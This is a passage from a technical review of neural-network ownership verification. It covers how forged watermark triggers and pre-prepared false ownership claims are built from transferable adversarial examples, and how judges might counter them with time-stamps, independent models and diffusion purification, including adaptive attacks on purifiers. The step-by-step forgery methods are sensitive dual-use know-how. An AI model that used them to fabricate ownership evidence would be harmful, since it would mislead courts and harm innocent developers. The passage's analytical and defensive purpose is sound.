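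The forged patterns worked about as well as the originals. A ResNet-18 gave the target label to 81.0% of ImageNet pictures with a faint line, one of the original patterns, and to 86.9% of those with its forgery. In 32 such comparisons by Li and colleagues, the forged pattern's success rate was never more than 1.2 percentage points below the original's.

Statistical tests couldn't distinguish the forgery from the original either. For the same kind of line on CIFAR-10, the probability of a response this strong by chance was 5.0 × 10⁻⁵⁴ for the original and 1.4 × 10⁻¹²¹ for the forgery. On models not trained on the marked data, neither pattern produced a significant response.

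Li and colleagues conclude that the forgery casts reasonable doubt on the owner's claim. The forgery does show that a model's response to a pattern can't prove by itself who created the pattern. But the accused developer still has to explain why their model reacts to the owner's pattern when clean models don't. The owner's pattern also appears on a tenth of the published pictures, while the forged one appears on none. A judge who examines the dataset should therefore give the counterclaim little weight, if the owner can show that their pattern was already in the data when the accused developer downloaded it.

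### When both claims match

In a dispute over a model, the judge has less evidence. Suppose the owner submits 100 triggers and the thief submits another 100. All the labels are wrong, yet the disputed model outputs the submitted label for every trigger in both sets. Luck can't explain either result. Each side says that the other used adversarial examples, and either could be telling the truth. Lee and colleagues agree that a judge can't tell from the triggers and labels alone which claim is fraudulent.

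Asking for earlier versions of the model exposes a mark that a thief has added, but it may not help here. The thief made the triggers on an exact copy of the owner's marked model, so they also work on the owner's copy. The owner therefore can't produce a marked version without the thief's "mark". An older, unmarked version would be useful evidence, but an owner who trained the model with their own triggers from the start, as Adi and colleagues recommend, never had one.

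Lee and colleagues think that thieves have little motive to make a rival claim unless they also hide the owner's mark, because they would need further proof to win. This may be true of a thief who wants to be recognised as the owner. But if the accuser has to prove the claim, a thief who only wants to keep running the service needs evidence just as strong as the accuser's, not stronger.

If the owner and a thief both present triggers, the earlier time-stamp decides between them. Suppose the owner commits to the triggers in March and releases the model in April, and the thief steals it in May. The thief can't make triggers for the model until they have access to it, so their commitment will date from May at the earliest, and the owner's claim wins. This reasoning fails if someone can prepare matching triggers before the model exists, which is sometimes possible because some adversarial examples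 transfer to later models.

The comparison fails if the true owner never registered anything:

| Owner's commitment | Thief's commitment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | After release | The owner wins |
| None | None | Undecided |
| None | After release | Undecided, if the judge also checks the release date |
| None | After a leak but before release | The thief may win |

A judge who favours the oldest commitment would give the third case to the thief, who made the only one. The judge should also ask whether the commitment is older than the first reliable record of the model. If the owner's service was public in April, a commitment from May doesn't prove ownership. This check doesn't prove the owner's claim, but it stops the thief from winning with a date alone.

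Even this check fails if the model leaks before its release. The thief can then register forged triggers before there is any public sign of the model, and the dates will wrongly suggest that the thief is the owner. An owner who registers after discovering the theft is too late, because the thief's commitment will be older.

Li and colleagues say that dataset owners seldom use time-stamps because of the cost and complexity. A model owner without a time-stamp has to rely on training logs, intermediate versions of the model and the original training data, which a thief is unlikely to have in full.

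## False claims prepared before the accused model exists

A time-stamp defeats most forgers because nobody can fit triggers to a particular model before that model exists. Liu and colleagues avoided this limit by making triggers that fit nearly any competent model for the same task. A dishonest accuser can register such a set today, wait for another company to release a model, and accuse it of theft. This is called a false claim, to distinguish it from evidence forgery, where the forger already has access to the finished model.

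### An old commitment to dishonest triggers

Liu and colleagues write an ownership claim as a tuple:

claim = (x, y, aux, cm)

Here x is the set of trigger inputs, y contains their labels, and aux is any other data the scheme needs, such as a key. The time-stamped commitment described earlier, cm, fixes all three, along with the accuser's identity and model.

The judge's checks don't reveal how the accuser made the pictures. An honest owner gives some pictures wrong labels and trains a model to output those labels. A dishonest accuser trains an ordinary model and then alters pictures until that model mislabels them. Either way, the accuser has a model that gives the registered labels.

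Suppose the accuser registers a set of triggers in January, and an unrelated company starts training its model in March and releases it in June. A judge who relies on the earlier date will wrongly side with the accuser, who didn't need to see the company's model to prepare the false claim. The date would be good evidence against forgery if the accuser had to fit the triggers to an existing model. Time-stamping the model in June doesn't help the company either, because a time-stamp only protects a developer against claims registered after it.

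### Making triggers that fit future models

The accuser needs pictures that will mislead a network nobody has trained yet. Liu and colleagues make them like this:

1. Train a model for the task, which the accuser will later present as the stolen original.
2. Train several more models for the same task, as stand-ins for the ones other developers will build.
3. Alter each picture, within a perturbation budget, until all these models tend to get it wrong.
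4. Record the wrong labels and time-stamp the commitment.

For the third step, the accuser adds up the losses of all the models:

𝓛(x̂, y) = L(F_A(x̂), y) + Σ_F β_F · L(F(x̂), y)

Here x̂ is the altered picture, F_A is the accuser's own model, and F is each of the stand-in models. In an untargeted attack, y is the true label, and the accuser changes the picture to raise the total loss. In a targeted attack, y is the chosen wrong label, and the accuser changes the picture to lower the total loss. The search takes 100 steps similar to PGD's.

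Each weight β_F is one divided by the number of stand-ins, so the stand-ins together count as much as the accuser's own model. The accuser's model needs a large weight because it also has to pass the judge's test.

The extra models help because each network has its own quirks as well as weaknesses it shares with others, and a change that misleads one network may exploit only a quirk. Suppose, as a simplification, that each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part and an independent quirk of typical size 1. Averaging the gradients of 11 models equally keeps the shared part and shrinks the quirks to 1/√11, or about 0.30. The weights used here shrink them only to about 0.52, so an accuser who gave the stand-ins more weight might get better transfer.

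Liu and colleagues started with two stand-in models per dataset and added more until the match rate was high enough, ending with ten for CIFAR-10, eight for ImageNet and two for a dataset of faces. A real accuser can't measure the match rate on a model that doesn't exist yet, but can leave one of their own models out of the loss and test the triggers on it.

### The step that fails in the ownership theorem

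Adi and colleagues give a proof that nobody can prepare a successful claim in advance. Suppose a cheater commits to n triggers, of which n₁ are pictures with a true label, such as photographs of cars, and n₂ are abstract. The claim succeeds only if the model's output differs from the committed label on at most εn triggers, where ε is also the model's error rate.

A model with error rate ε below one half gives the true label for at least (1 − ε)n₁ of the photographs. The committed labels for these are all wrong, so the model misses at least (1 − ε)n₁ of them, which is more than εn₁. The proof assumes that the model answers at random on the abstract pictures, so with L classes it misses (L − 1)n₂/L of them on average, which is also more than εn₂. Altogether the model misses more than εn labels, so the claim fails.

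A model's error rate on ordinary pictures does not predict its error rate on pictures the accuser has chosen. In one of the tests by Liu and colleagues, the innocent CIFAR-10 model classified 86.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly. It would get about 14 of 100 such pictures wrong if they were drawn at random, so it could match at most about 14 wrong labels. On the accuser's 100 altered pictures, it matched about 94 wrong labels. Both results are possible because accuracy is an average, and the altered pictures are far too small a share of all possible pictures to affect it.

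The formal definition also allows a stricter reading, in which a newly trained model must be right with probability at least 1 − ε on each picture. The step is valid under that reading, but ordinary networks don't meet the condition, because transferable adversarial examples are pictures that most newly trained models get wrong.

The argument about abstract pictures has a similar gap, since it assumes that the cheat chooses the pictures independently of the accused model. The cheat has never seen that model but has trained others on similar data. Those models make similar mistakes, so pictures chosen using them may not be independent of the accused model.

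### False claims against other schemes

Liu and colleagues attacked six schemes. Against Adi and colleagues' watermark, the accuser can use an untargeted attack and register whatever wrong label comes out. The labels should be random, but a judge who sees only the finished list can't tell whether they are.

EWE gives all its triggers the same label, so the accuser needs a targeted attack. The accuser adds the usual pattern to pictures from one class, then alters them further until the models assign them the target label.

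A third scheme, a "blind" watermark, uses an extra network to hide the trigger so well that a marked picture looks like an ordinary one. An accuser without that network can use an adversarial example instead, because one made with only small changes to a picture also looks ordinary. The scheme's designers had argued that nobody could make working triggers without the network.

Against *DAWN*, the accuser exploits the weakness in its keyed function described earlier. The accuser computes each label first, then makes a targeted adversarial example for it, and tells the judge that the pictures came from a customer. *DAWN* also requires that the accuser's own model not give the false labels, which the accuser can ensure by training it to classify the altered pictures correctly.

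The fifth scheme uses adversarial examples as a fingerprint. An honest owner chooses examples that don't fool independent models, but a dishonest accuser drops that requirement.

Dataset inference, another fingerprint, tests whether the suspect model was trained on the owner's data. A model's training pictures tend to lie further from its decision boundary than pictures it was not trained on. The owner trains a small second model to recognise this difference and applies it to the suspect's answers. A false accuser alters their "private" pictures so that they lie unusually far from the boundary. This effect also transfers, so an independent model appears to have been trained on those pictures.

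Frontier stitching uses correct labels, so the accuser can register ordinary pictures that any good model will classify correctly. The false claim succeeds unless the judge checks that independent models misclassify those pictures.

### Match rates on innocent models

Each test used 100 triggers and let each colour value change by at most 16 steps out of 255. Liu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 in two so that the accuser's and suspect's models trained on different pictures, and they gave the models different architectures. The accuser's model, a wide 28-layer network, was 89.3% accurate, and the suspect's, a ResNet-34, was 86.3% accurate. Liu and colleagues did the same with ten classes of ImageNet, using a ResNet-18 for the accuser and a VGG-13 for the suspect.

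For the third test, they trained the accuser's model on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, and tried the triggers on Rekognition, Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, without knowing its architecture or training data.

The table shows the innocent model's match rate in per cent, averaged over five runs. The brackets contain the mixed threshold and the stricter extracted threshold, both explained in the section on setting the threshold. The figures for dataset inference are effect sizes, which measure how different the two groups of pictures appear.

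| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ten classes | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract images, random labels | 94.3 (29.0 / 48.0) | 72.6 (23.5 / 32.0) | 68.4 (42.4 / 59.0) |
| EWE | 69.3 (32.9 / 64.0) | 87.6 (37.5 / 63.0) | 68.0 (2.9 / 2.0) |
| Blind watermark | 94.3 (61.5 / 100) | 72.6 (65.0 / 100) | 68.4 (55.5 / 56.0) |
| *DAWN* | 69.3 (38.5 / 76.0) | 87.6 (42.5 / 82.0) | 68.0 (26.0 / 45.0) |
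| Adversarial fingerprint | 94.3 (57.5 / 87.0) | 72.6 (30.0 / 46.0) | 68.4 (28.5 / 36.0) |
| Dataset inference | 100 (81.4 / 72.8) | 100 (69.6 / 62.6) | 99.9 (14.1 / 8.2) |

Every false claim beat the mixed threshold. Liu and colleagues name the blind watermark as the only scheme that resisted false claims under the extracted threshold, though their figures show that *DAWN* also did on CIFAR-10, where the false claim scored 69.3% against a threshold of 76.0%. The blind watermark's result means little because its threshold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet was 100%. A model has to score above the threshold, so even an honest owner could never prove ownership. On faces, where the threshold was 56%, the false claim succeeded.

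A false claim is easier to make when the accuser uses the same architecture as the accused developer. When both sides used the same architecture but different CIFAR-10 images, the match rate was 98% for untargeted triggers and 100% for targeted ones. Developers often reuse well-known architectures, so an accuser has a fair chance of guessing the right one.

The Rekognition result is impressive given how little the accuser knew about the service, but the model could answer only male or female. In five sample photographs listed by Liu and colleagues, the service's confidence went from at least 99.8% female to 99.9% male in four cases and 88.3% male in the fifth. A model guessing between two labels would match half the triggers on average, and it would reach 68 matches in 100 about once in 5,000 tries. A judge who wanted a false-match chance below one in a million would require 74 matches and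 reject this claim. However, the accuser could meet that standard by registering 200 triggers and matching 136, the same 68% rate, because a guessing model would do that less than once in a million tries.

For dataset inference on CIFAR-10, a false claim may succeed even if the accuser doesn't cheat. With honest evidence, independent models had effect sizes as high as 90%, well above the extracted threshold of 72.8%, because their training data resembled the accuser's. Rekognition gives a clearer test of the attack, since the effect size was 0.0 with honest evidence and 99.9% with the altered pictures.

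### What the accuser needs

Making a trigger set took between 8.8 and 19.1 minutes on one Tesla V100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training each stand-in took another 18 minutes for CIFAR-10, 11 for ImageNet and 67.5 for the faces. With ten stand-ins, the CIFAR-10 attack therefore took about three and a quarter hours, plus the time to train the accuser's own model. The accuser only has to do this once to threaten every later model for the task.

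The accuser's model can be much less accurate than the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, an accuser whose model had 75.0% accuracy could beat every mixed threshold against a suspect model with 86.3%. On ImageNet, 71.3% was enough against a suspect model with 85.9%. A small company could therefore make a plausible false claim against a competitor with a much better model. The gap in accuracy might make a judge suspicious, but it could also have an innocent explanation, because an earlier version of a product is often worse than a later one.

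The main obstacle for a false accuser is getting suitable data. Liu and colleagues assume that the accuser has pictures from the same distribution as the suspect's training data, and in two of their three tests the data came from the same collection. A company with private medical scans may be much safer, because outsiders can't train good stand-ins for its model. The attack remains untested without such data, although the Rekognition result suggests that public data may be close enough for common tasks.

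### Trying the triggers on other models

A judge can detect forged triggers by running them on models known to be independent of both parties. The accuser designed the triggers to produce the claimed outputs on models in general, so they should do so on these models too, while an honest owner's triggers should not.

Liu and colleagues propose that the judge reject a claim if all of the judge's independent models come out as stolen. That rule is too lenient, because triggers that fit four out of five independent models would pass it and still give an innocent suspect an 80% chance of losing. With random labels and ten classes, an honest owner's 100 triggers almost never reach 30 matches on an independent model, so 30 or more matches on any of the judge's models is reason enough to reject the claim.

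The judge needs suitable data to train such models, which is the same difficulty the accuser faces. Small classifiers are fairly cheap to train, and the judge can reuse them in later disputes. For larger models, the judge would probably have to borrow ones that other developers have built.

An accuser could also study the judge's models by bringing many disputes, then make triggers that falsely implicate other models but not those. Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or making each one expensive. Announcing only the verdict would also help, because each dispute would then reveal very little.

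This check works only with registration. Without a time-stamp, the accuser can fit the triggers to the suspect's model alone, and the judge's models will behave as they would on honest evidence.

### Taking the choice away from the accuser

The judge can also issue the triggers. An owner would apply for a set before training the watermark in, and would have no chance to alter the pictures. This removes the cause of the problem, but the owner has to involve the judge for every model they release, even though few end up in a dispute, and the judge has to keep every set of triggers secret. In *iSeal*, a similar scheme for language models, only the judge manages and sends the secret prompts.

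For fingerprints, the owner can register only their identity and model, and the judge can search that model for distinctive inputs once a dispute arises. These inputs must not transfer to independent models, since ordinary adversarial examples could implicate an innocent suspect even if the judge makes them.

The method doesn't suit *DAWN*, whose triggers come from customers, or dataset inference, where the accuser can tamper with the training data beforehand. Liu and colleagues suggest that *DAWN* customers sign their queries so that the accuser can't alter them later. A customer could save effort by signing one hash covering many queries. An accuser could still persuade a customer to submit altered pictures, and the proposed remedy of punishing that customer may be unrealistic.

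Another idea is to make the accuser prove that they followed the scheme, using verifiable computation, which lets a checker confirm that a program ran correctly without rerunning it. But the accuser chooses a watermark's pictures freely, and a proof of the later steps cannot show that they chose honestly. They could start with adversarial examples and truthfully prove the rest. For a fingerprint, the proof would also have to cover the training of the accuser's model, which Liu and colleagues think would take far too much computation.

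Restricting what the accuser can choose is easier. Computing the labels from a joint hash of the pictures, as described earlier, does this, and it seems a better general solution for watermarks than asking a judge to issue every trigger set.

*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* describes triggers generated from a key. The owner may time-stamp either a hash of the key or separate commitments to the triggers. Only the hash protects against altered pictures, and only if the judge regenerates the whole set from the key. An accuser could still test thousands of keys on their own models and register the one that gets the most matches by chance, so the judge should demand far more matches than a 1% error rate requires.

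### Making the suspect's model harder to fool

The accused party can defend against false claims with adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Liu and colleagues did this to the suspect CIFAR-10 model, using PGD with a budget of 16. The match rate for untargeted triggers fell from 94.3% to 32.5%, and the model's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 83.1%.

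They conclude that adversarial training can be effective, but an innocent developer with a match rate of 32.5% could still lose, because that rate is above the 29.0% mixed threshold for Adi and colleagues' watermark and far above what chance would produce. The defence would succeed under the stricter threshold of 48%, or under the mixed thresholds for the blind watermark and the adversarial fingerprint.

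Adversarial training also burdens developers who have stolen nothing. They must accept a less accurate model and three to thirty times as much training in case someone accuses them one day. The accuser can respond by altering the images more, although a judge may then notice that they look wrong.

Instead of strengthening the suspect's model, the judge could try to clean the pictures before using them. The next section covers this method, called purification. Liu and colleagues say in their conference slides that it is too slow for real-time prediction, but a judge doesn't need real-time results.

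### Fingerprints with a prescribed pattern

Shao and colleagues found that false claims also work against fingerprints that compare how two models respond to the same inputs. Here the accuser does the opposite of making adversarial examples and makes pictures unusually easy:

x̄ = x − γ · sign(∇ₓJ)

J is the model's loss on the correct label, and γ is the size of the change. Lowering the loss makes both the model and independent models more confident in the right answer. Their outputs then look alike, as if one model came from another.

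With a fingerprint called ModelDiff, the distance between a source model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093 on a dataset of dog breeds, below the 0.108 average for models derived from the source. With a second method, Zest, the distance for independent models fell from 0.177 to 0.114 but stayed above the 0.095 for derived models.

Shao and colleagues blame the lack of a target, since these methods accept any output as long as the two models agree on it. Their alternative, FIT-Print, makes the owner register a particular pattern of 256 bits, such as a small black-and-white logo. The owner then searches for slight changes to pictures that make the model's answers spell out that pattern. In one version, FIT-ModelDiff, each bit comes from a pair of pictures:

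bit i = sign( cos(M(xᵢ + rᵢ), M(xᵢ)) − cos α )

M(xᵢ) is the model's list of probabilities for picture xᵢ, and rᵢ is the change made to that picture. The cosine is 1 when the model gives the same probabilities for the original and changed pictures, and it falls as the probabilities diverge. Shao and colleagues set cos α at about 0.92, so the bit is positive if the change barely affects the probabilities and negative if it affects them a lot. The other version, FIT-LIME, covers parts of a picture and derives each bit from how much one square affects the model's uncertainty.

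The judge rules that a model is derived if less than 31.6% of the pattern's bits are wrong. Both versions recognised all 48 derived models, including extracted ones, with at most 22.7% of bits wrong. They raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models, whereas IPGuard, an older fingerprint, raised them in 30.6% of these comparisons.

That comparison is less demanding than it looks. Shao and colleagues used two flower classifiers and two dog-breed classifiers as source models, and for each one they counted the copies of the other three as independent. Two-thirds of the comparisons were therefore with copies of a model for the other task, but a false claim is most dangerous between models for the same task.

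They also tested an accuser who knows the scheme and adds independent models to the search, much as Liu and colleagues do. The share of wrong bits on innocent models hardly changed and always stayed above the threshold. This result is encouraging, but the added models had been trained on ImageNet and not on flowers or dogs, so the accuser was less prepared than in the attack on CIFAR-10.

The theory behind FIT-Print is also weaker than it appears. Shao and colleagues argue that targeted adversarial examples transfer less well than untargeted ones. Liu and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where the match rate was 87.6% for targeted triggers and 72.6% for untargeted ones. An untargeted trigger only counts if the suspect makes the same mistake as the accuser's model, and on ImageNet different networks tended to make different mistakes.

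The calculation behind the threshold puts the chance of a successful false claim below one in a billion, assuming that each bit on an independent model matches with probability 1/2. If that were true, independent models would get about 50% of the bits wrong, give or take 3 percentage points. When Shao and colleagues let the judge see only the winning label, independent models got an average of 36.9% wrong for FIT-ModelDiff and 39.9% for FIT-LIME. No innocent model fell below the threshold, but the one-in-a-billion figure can't be right for that setting.

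FIT-ModelDiff may also be open to a simple attack that the adaptive test doesn't cover. The accuser controls both pictures in each pair. For every positive bit, they can leave the picture unchanged, so any model will give the same answer twice. For every negative bit, they need a change that makes most models give any different answer, which is an ordinary untargeted attack. If half the 256 bits are positive, those 128 match automatically. The judge tolerates 80 wrong bits, so only 48 of the other 128 (37.5%) have to transfer to the suspect model. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues achieved a far higher transfer rate on a harder task, in which the suspect model had to give one particular wrong label.

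The trick doesn't carry over directly to FIT-LIME, and a judge who tested the images on independent models would probably detect it. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't formally proved resistance to false claims.

### Secret orders and secret keys

Since Liu and colleagues presented their attack in August 2024, other researchers have tried to make the required answer more complicated. *SWAP* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) protects soft prompts, small sets of learned numbers that adapt a large model to a task. The model in this case is CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. The owner picks several extra classes unrelated to the task and trains the prompt so that the model ranks them in a secret order without changing its normal answer.

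Ten extra classes can appear in about 3.6 million orders, so a model is unlikely to match the registered order by chance. But an accuser can choose the order as well as the pictures. They could run the public CLIP model on a picture, see how it ranks ten classes and register that order. Many other people's soft prompts might then produce a similar order, because CLIP models with different prompts share nearly all their weights. The prompt usually accounts for less than 0.1% of the total. To prevent this, a judge could assign the order at random or test it on unrelated prompts.

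TOPMark uses a fixed rule with a key to read a bit from the probabilities of two secret groups of classes. Hu and colleagues chose a fixed rule because an accuser could fit a trainable one to somebody else's model. The accuser can't adjust the fixed rule after seeing the suspect model's outputs, but can still choose a key first and then alter pictures until several of their own models give the right bits.

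Choi and colleagues require the pictures to be links of a hash chain, which an accuser can't turn into adversarial examples. A risk remains because networks tend to put most noise pictures in one class, so the judge still has to require many matches.

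## Purifying submitted evidence before judging it

A forged trigger relies on a small, calculated change to a picture. If the judge removes that change before querying the suspect's model, the model should return to its ordinary answer and the match should disappear. A genuine trigger should still match, because the owner trained the model to link the picture itself with its label. Bao and colleagues add this purification step to their hash-based protocol.

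The judge computes the labels from the original pictures and sends only the purified ones to the suspect's API. A trigger x counts as a match if

f(P(x)) = h(x)

where h is the hash rule that gives each picture its label, P is the purifier and f is the suspect's model. The labels can't come from the purified pictures, because any change to a picture gives it a new hash. For registered triggers, the judge would use the committed label instead of h(x).

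### Two purifiers

A low-pass filter is the simpler of the two. It converts the picture into frequencies with a Fourier transform, deletes the high ones, which hold the fine detail, and converts the rest back into a picture. The filter keeps the frequency (u, v) or deletes it according to

L_R(u, v) = 1 if √(u² + v²) ≤ R, and 0 otherwise

Here u and v count outwards from zero, which represents the picture's average colour. A smaller radius R removes more detail. In a CIFAR-10 picture of 32 by 32 pixels, no frequency is more than 22.6 from the centre, so a radius of 25 changes nothing. A radius of 9 keeps 253 of the 1,024 frequencies, about a quarter. If a forger has alternately raised and lowered neighbouring pixels across the picture, this filter removes the entire change because it is all fine detail.

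DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, rebuilds the picture instead of filtering it. It works like this:

1. Mix the picture x with random noise z: x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z.
2. Use a diffusion model trained on clean pictures to remove a little of the noise.
3. Repeat the second step until no noise is left.
4. Give the result to the classifier.

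Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, write one step of the noise removal as

dx = −½ β(t) [x + 2s(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw

The network s estimates the direction that would make the noisy picture more like a clean one. Time t runs backwards to zero, and β(t) sets the step size. The term dw adds a little fresh noise, so the same picture comes out slightly different each time.

The noise added in the first step hides the forger's change. If α is 0.9 and colour values run from −1 to 1, a change of 8/255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes about 0.06, while the noise has a typical size of 0.32, roughly five times as large. The diffusion model removes both, since neither looks like part of a clean picture. Some of the forger's change survives if there is too little noise, but with too much the model may rebuild a cat as a dog.

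Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure can't defend against colour changes. This could matter in a dispute, because a forger can shift colours instead of adding fine noise.

### The experiment on forged evidence

Bao and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet18, a variant of the usual 18-layer network. For the genuine evidence, they gave hash labels to 1,000 training pictures, 100 from each class, and trained the model on them. For the forged evidence, they used the two sets of PGD triggers described earlier, made from 1,000 test pictures, also 100 per class. One set limited the change to each colour value to 8/255, and the other limited the size of the whole change to 0.5. The paper prints these two limits in the opposite order, but a limit of 0.5 on each colour value would ruin the pictures. They also made untargeted adversarial examples from ordinary test pictures,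 to see whether purification restored the right answer. They used DiffPure for all the purification.

The table gives match rates for the triggers and accuracy on the test pictures, both in per cent. The last two columns are for a second model trained on filtered pictures.

| Pictures | Standard model, unpurified | Standard model, purified | Second model, unpurified | Second model, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
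| Genuine triggers | 99 | 59 | 99 | 83 |
| Forged triggers, budget 8/255 | 100 | 12 | 100 | 12 |
| Forged triggers, budget 0.5 | 100 | 7 | 99 | 7 |
| Ordinary test pictures | 94 | 87 | 94 | 90 |
| Adversarial test pictures, 8/255 | 0 | 49 | 0 | 54 |
| Adversarial test pictures, 0.5 | 0 | 70 | 1 | 73 |

After purification, the model gave the forger's labels for only about 10% of the forged evidence, which is the rate expected from guessing. Purification restored the correct answer for only about half of the adversarial test pictures with perturbations of 8/255, but the judge only needs the model to stop giving the forger's label, even if its new answer is wrong.

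The damage to the genuine evidence is more worrying. Purification lowered the standard model's accuracy by 7 percentage points on ordinary pictures and by 40 on its own triggers. This is probably because the model has to recognise each trigger as one particular picture to give it a label that contradicts what it shows. After purification, a picture of a cat still looks like a cat, but it may differ too much from the memorised picture for the model to give it that label.

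### Training the mark to survive purification

The remedy is to train the model on pictures that have already lost some detail. The owner may not know which purifier the judge will choose, so Bao and colleagues use the low-pass filter as a stand-in for all of them. The objective is

minimise over f: (1/|D|) · Σ L(f(Q_R(x)), y)

where D is the training data, Q_R is the filter with radius R, and L is the usual loss. The labels y stay the same, so the model learns to give the same answer with less detail to go on.

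The filtering gets stronger as training continues. For each picture, the owner draws R from a bell curve centred on a maximum radius, R_max, with a standard deviation of R_max − R_min, and redraws if R falls outside the range from R_min to R_max. (The paper prints the standard deviation as R_min − R_min, which would be zero.) R_min falls steadily during training, so the range widens to include stronger filtering, though mild filtering remains the most common.

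If R_max is 25 and R_min falls from 21 to 9, the average radius starts at about 23 and ends below 18. The strongest filter removes about 1% of the frequencies in a CIFAR-10 picture at first and three-quarters of them by the end. A model trained on heavily filtered pictures from the start might never learn the fine details that help it with unfiltered ones.

The second model matched 83% of its purified triggers, compared with 59% for the standard model, and classified 90% of purified test pictures correctly, compared with 87%. It was no less accurate on unpurified pictures, and the forged evidence was no more successful against it. An owner who expects a judge to purify the evidence therefore has good reason to train this way. But the experiment used only one purifier, so it only weakly supports the claim that the method works with any purifier. The figures are also for the marked model itself,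 and a stolen copy that has lost part of the mark would start from a lower match rate.

### Twenty triggers and a threshold of ten

Suppose the judge purifies 20 triggers and upholds the claim if at least 10 of them match. If the triggers match independently, the binomial formula from the section on thresholds gives the chance that the claim succeeds, with the match rates from the experiment in place of 1/L. The judge makes a mistake by rejecting a claim based on genuine evidence or upholding one based on forged evidence. The last column shows the results if the judge requires only 7 matches.

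| Evidence | Chance that a trigger matches | Chance of a wrong decision, 10 matches required | Chance of a wrong decision, 7 matches required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, trained on filtered pictures | 83% | 1 in 7,900 | 1 in 4.3 million |
| Genuine, standard training | 59% | 15% | 0.8% |
| Forged, budget 8/255 | 12% | 1 in 28,000 | 0.7% |

With a threshold of 10, about one honest owner in seven would lose after standard training. Training on filtered pictures almost eliminates that risk. Lowering the threshold to 7 also helps the owner, although a forger then succeeds about once in 150 attempts.

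A larger trigger set makes both kinds of mistake even rarer. With 100 triggers and a threshold of 35, each happens in fewer than one in a million claims, even after standard training. An owner with plenty of triggers could therefore skip the special training if these results hold for their model and the judge's purifier.

Calculations that assume independent triggers may not hold, because the triggers all pass through the same purifier and so aren't fully independent. If the purifier's noise level is too high for the suspect's model, most of the triggers will fail together. The judge can check for this by first running the purified triggers on the accuser's own model.

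Because DiffPure is random, the judge could also purify each trigger several times and take a majority vote. If each purified copy of a forged trigger independently had a 12% chance of matching, at least three out of five copies would match only 1.4% of the time. For a genuine trigger with an 83% chance per copy, this would happen 96% of the time. Voting helps much less if some triggers nearly always survive purification and others almost never do. The judge should also fix the number of copies beforehand, since purifying a trigger until it matches would favour the forger.

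### Forgers who select their pictures

The 12% figure holds only if the forger submits every picture. A forger with 1,000 forged triggers can instead purify them before submitting any, and about 120 will still match. Some of those will have survived by luck, so the forger can purify each one several more times and submit the 20 that match most reliably. This requires no new attack method, and it could make the 12% figure meaningless.

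A forger may not need adversarial examples, because the standard model misclassifies 13% of purified test pictures. The forger can purify a few hundred ordinary photographs, keep those that the model consistently misclassifies, and adjust single pixels of each original, as described earlier, until its hash gives the same wrong label. Purification can't expose these triggers because they contain no adversarial perturbation to remove.

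Both tricks depend on hashing each picture separately, so a joint hash prevents them.

### Attacking through the purifier

The forger in the experiment by Bao and colleagues attacked the bare classifier, without using the purifier or knowing its settings. Purification generally does well under those conditions. *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), for example, reports that it neutralises attacks made on an unprotected ImageNet classifier. But a forger who expects the judge to purify the evidence will include a purifier in the attack. Instead of looking for a picture that the model labels "truck", they look for one that the model labels "truck" after purification. Each step of PGD then uses the gradient

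g = (1/K) · Σ_{k=1}^{K} ∇ₓ L(f(P_k(x)), t)

where t is the chosen label and P_k is the purifier with its k-th draw of random noise. Averaging over K draws favours changes that work whatever noise the judge's purifier happens to add. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

Against a low-pass filter, the attack is almost trivial. The filter is linear and leaves low frequencies alone, so if the forger's change δ contains only frequencies within the radius,

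P(x + δ) = P(x) + δ

and the whole change survives. A forger who doesn't know the radius can guess low. Other cheap purifiers also do badly. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacked AI agents that work on web-shop pages. Accuracy with JPEG compression as the defence fell from 40.0% to 8.3% when the attacker knew about it, and with added random noise it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%.

DiffPure is harder to attack because the gradient has to pass through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. For several years, this made it look safer than it was. According to *ADBM* (2024), earlier tests either failed to compute the full gradient or used too few steps or too few random draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-evaluations that challenged the original results. One of them put robust accuracy (the share of attacked pictures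 a model still gets right) at 45.83%. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, also tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion purifiers, according to *AMRM-Pure* (2026).

Kassis and colleagues found and corrected mistakes in all the earlier programs for computing these gradients. They also tested each attacked picture on several random purifications instead of one, and counted the attack as successful if any purified copy fooled the classifier. Robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. That test suits a spammer who can resubmit a message until it gets through, but it's too harsh for a judge who purifies each trigger a fixed number of times. A majority vote over several purified copies restored some of the protection.

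They then made a different kind of change, one that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels. This brought robust accuracy down to about 0%, even with the majority vote. The diffusion model tends to keep smooth changes because they look more like part of a natural picture.

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports CIFAR-10 results at the same two budgets that Bao and colleagues used. Under an adaptive version of PGD, a classifier protected by DiffPure classified 51% of attacked images correctly at 8/255 and 82% at 0.5. Bao and colleagues reported 49% and 70% under a weaker attack, so the choice of classifier and purifier settings evidently makes a large difference. Under the smooth attack, accuracy with a version of DiffPure was 0%.

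Two newer purifiers did much better in the same test: AAOpt scored 85% and a version of TARO scored 90%. Both repeatedly adjust the picture to make it more like a clean one, using a model of what adversarial changes look like. However, Wesego and Rooshenas designed both purifiers and ran the smooth attack on only 64 pictures in each of three trials. A simpler version of TARO kept 88% accuracy under the main attack, which approximates the gradient, but 71% under one that followed every step. A judge should wait for other researchers to attack these purifiers before relying on them, given how DiffPure's early results held up.

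### Secret settings

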